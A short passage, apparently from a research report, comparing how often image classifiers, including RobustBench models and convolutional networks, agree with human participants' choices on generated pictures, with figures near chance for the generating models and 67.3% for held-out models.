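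Each model matched individual people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made with it, which is no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The two models always gave opposite answers, so whenever one agreed with a person, the other did not. The average over all four models therefore had to be close to 50%, the chance level. One model or family could still have agreed with people consistently, but none did. When the team also took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks showed a weak positive match with people.

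A fairer test covered 17 other RobustBench models that had not been used to make the pictures. These models agreed with individual people on an average of 67.3% of the choices, while pairs of people agreed with each other on 81.3%.
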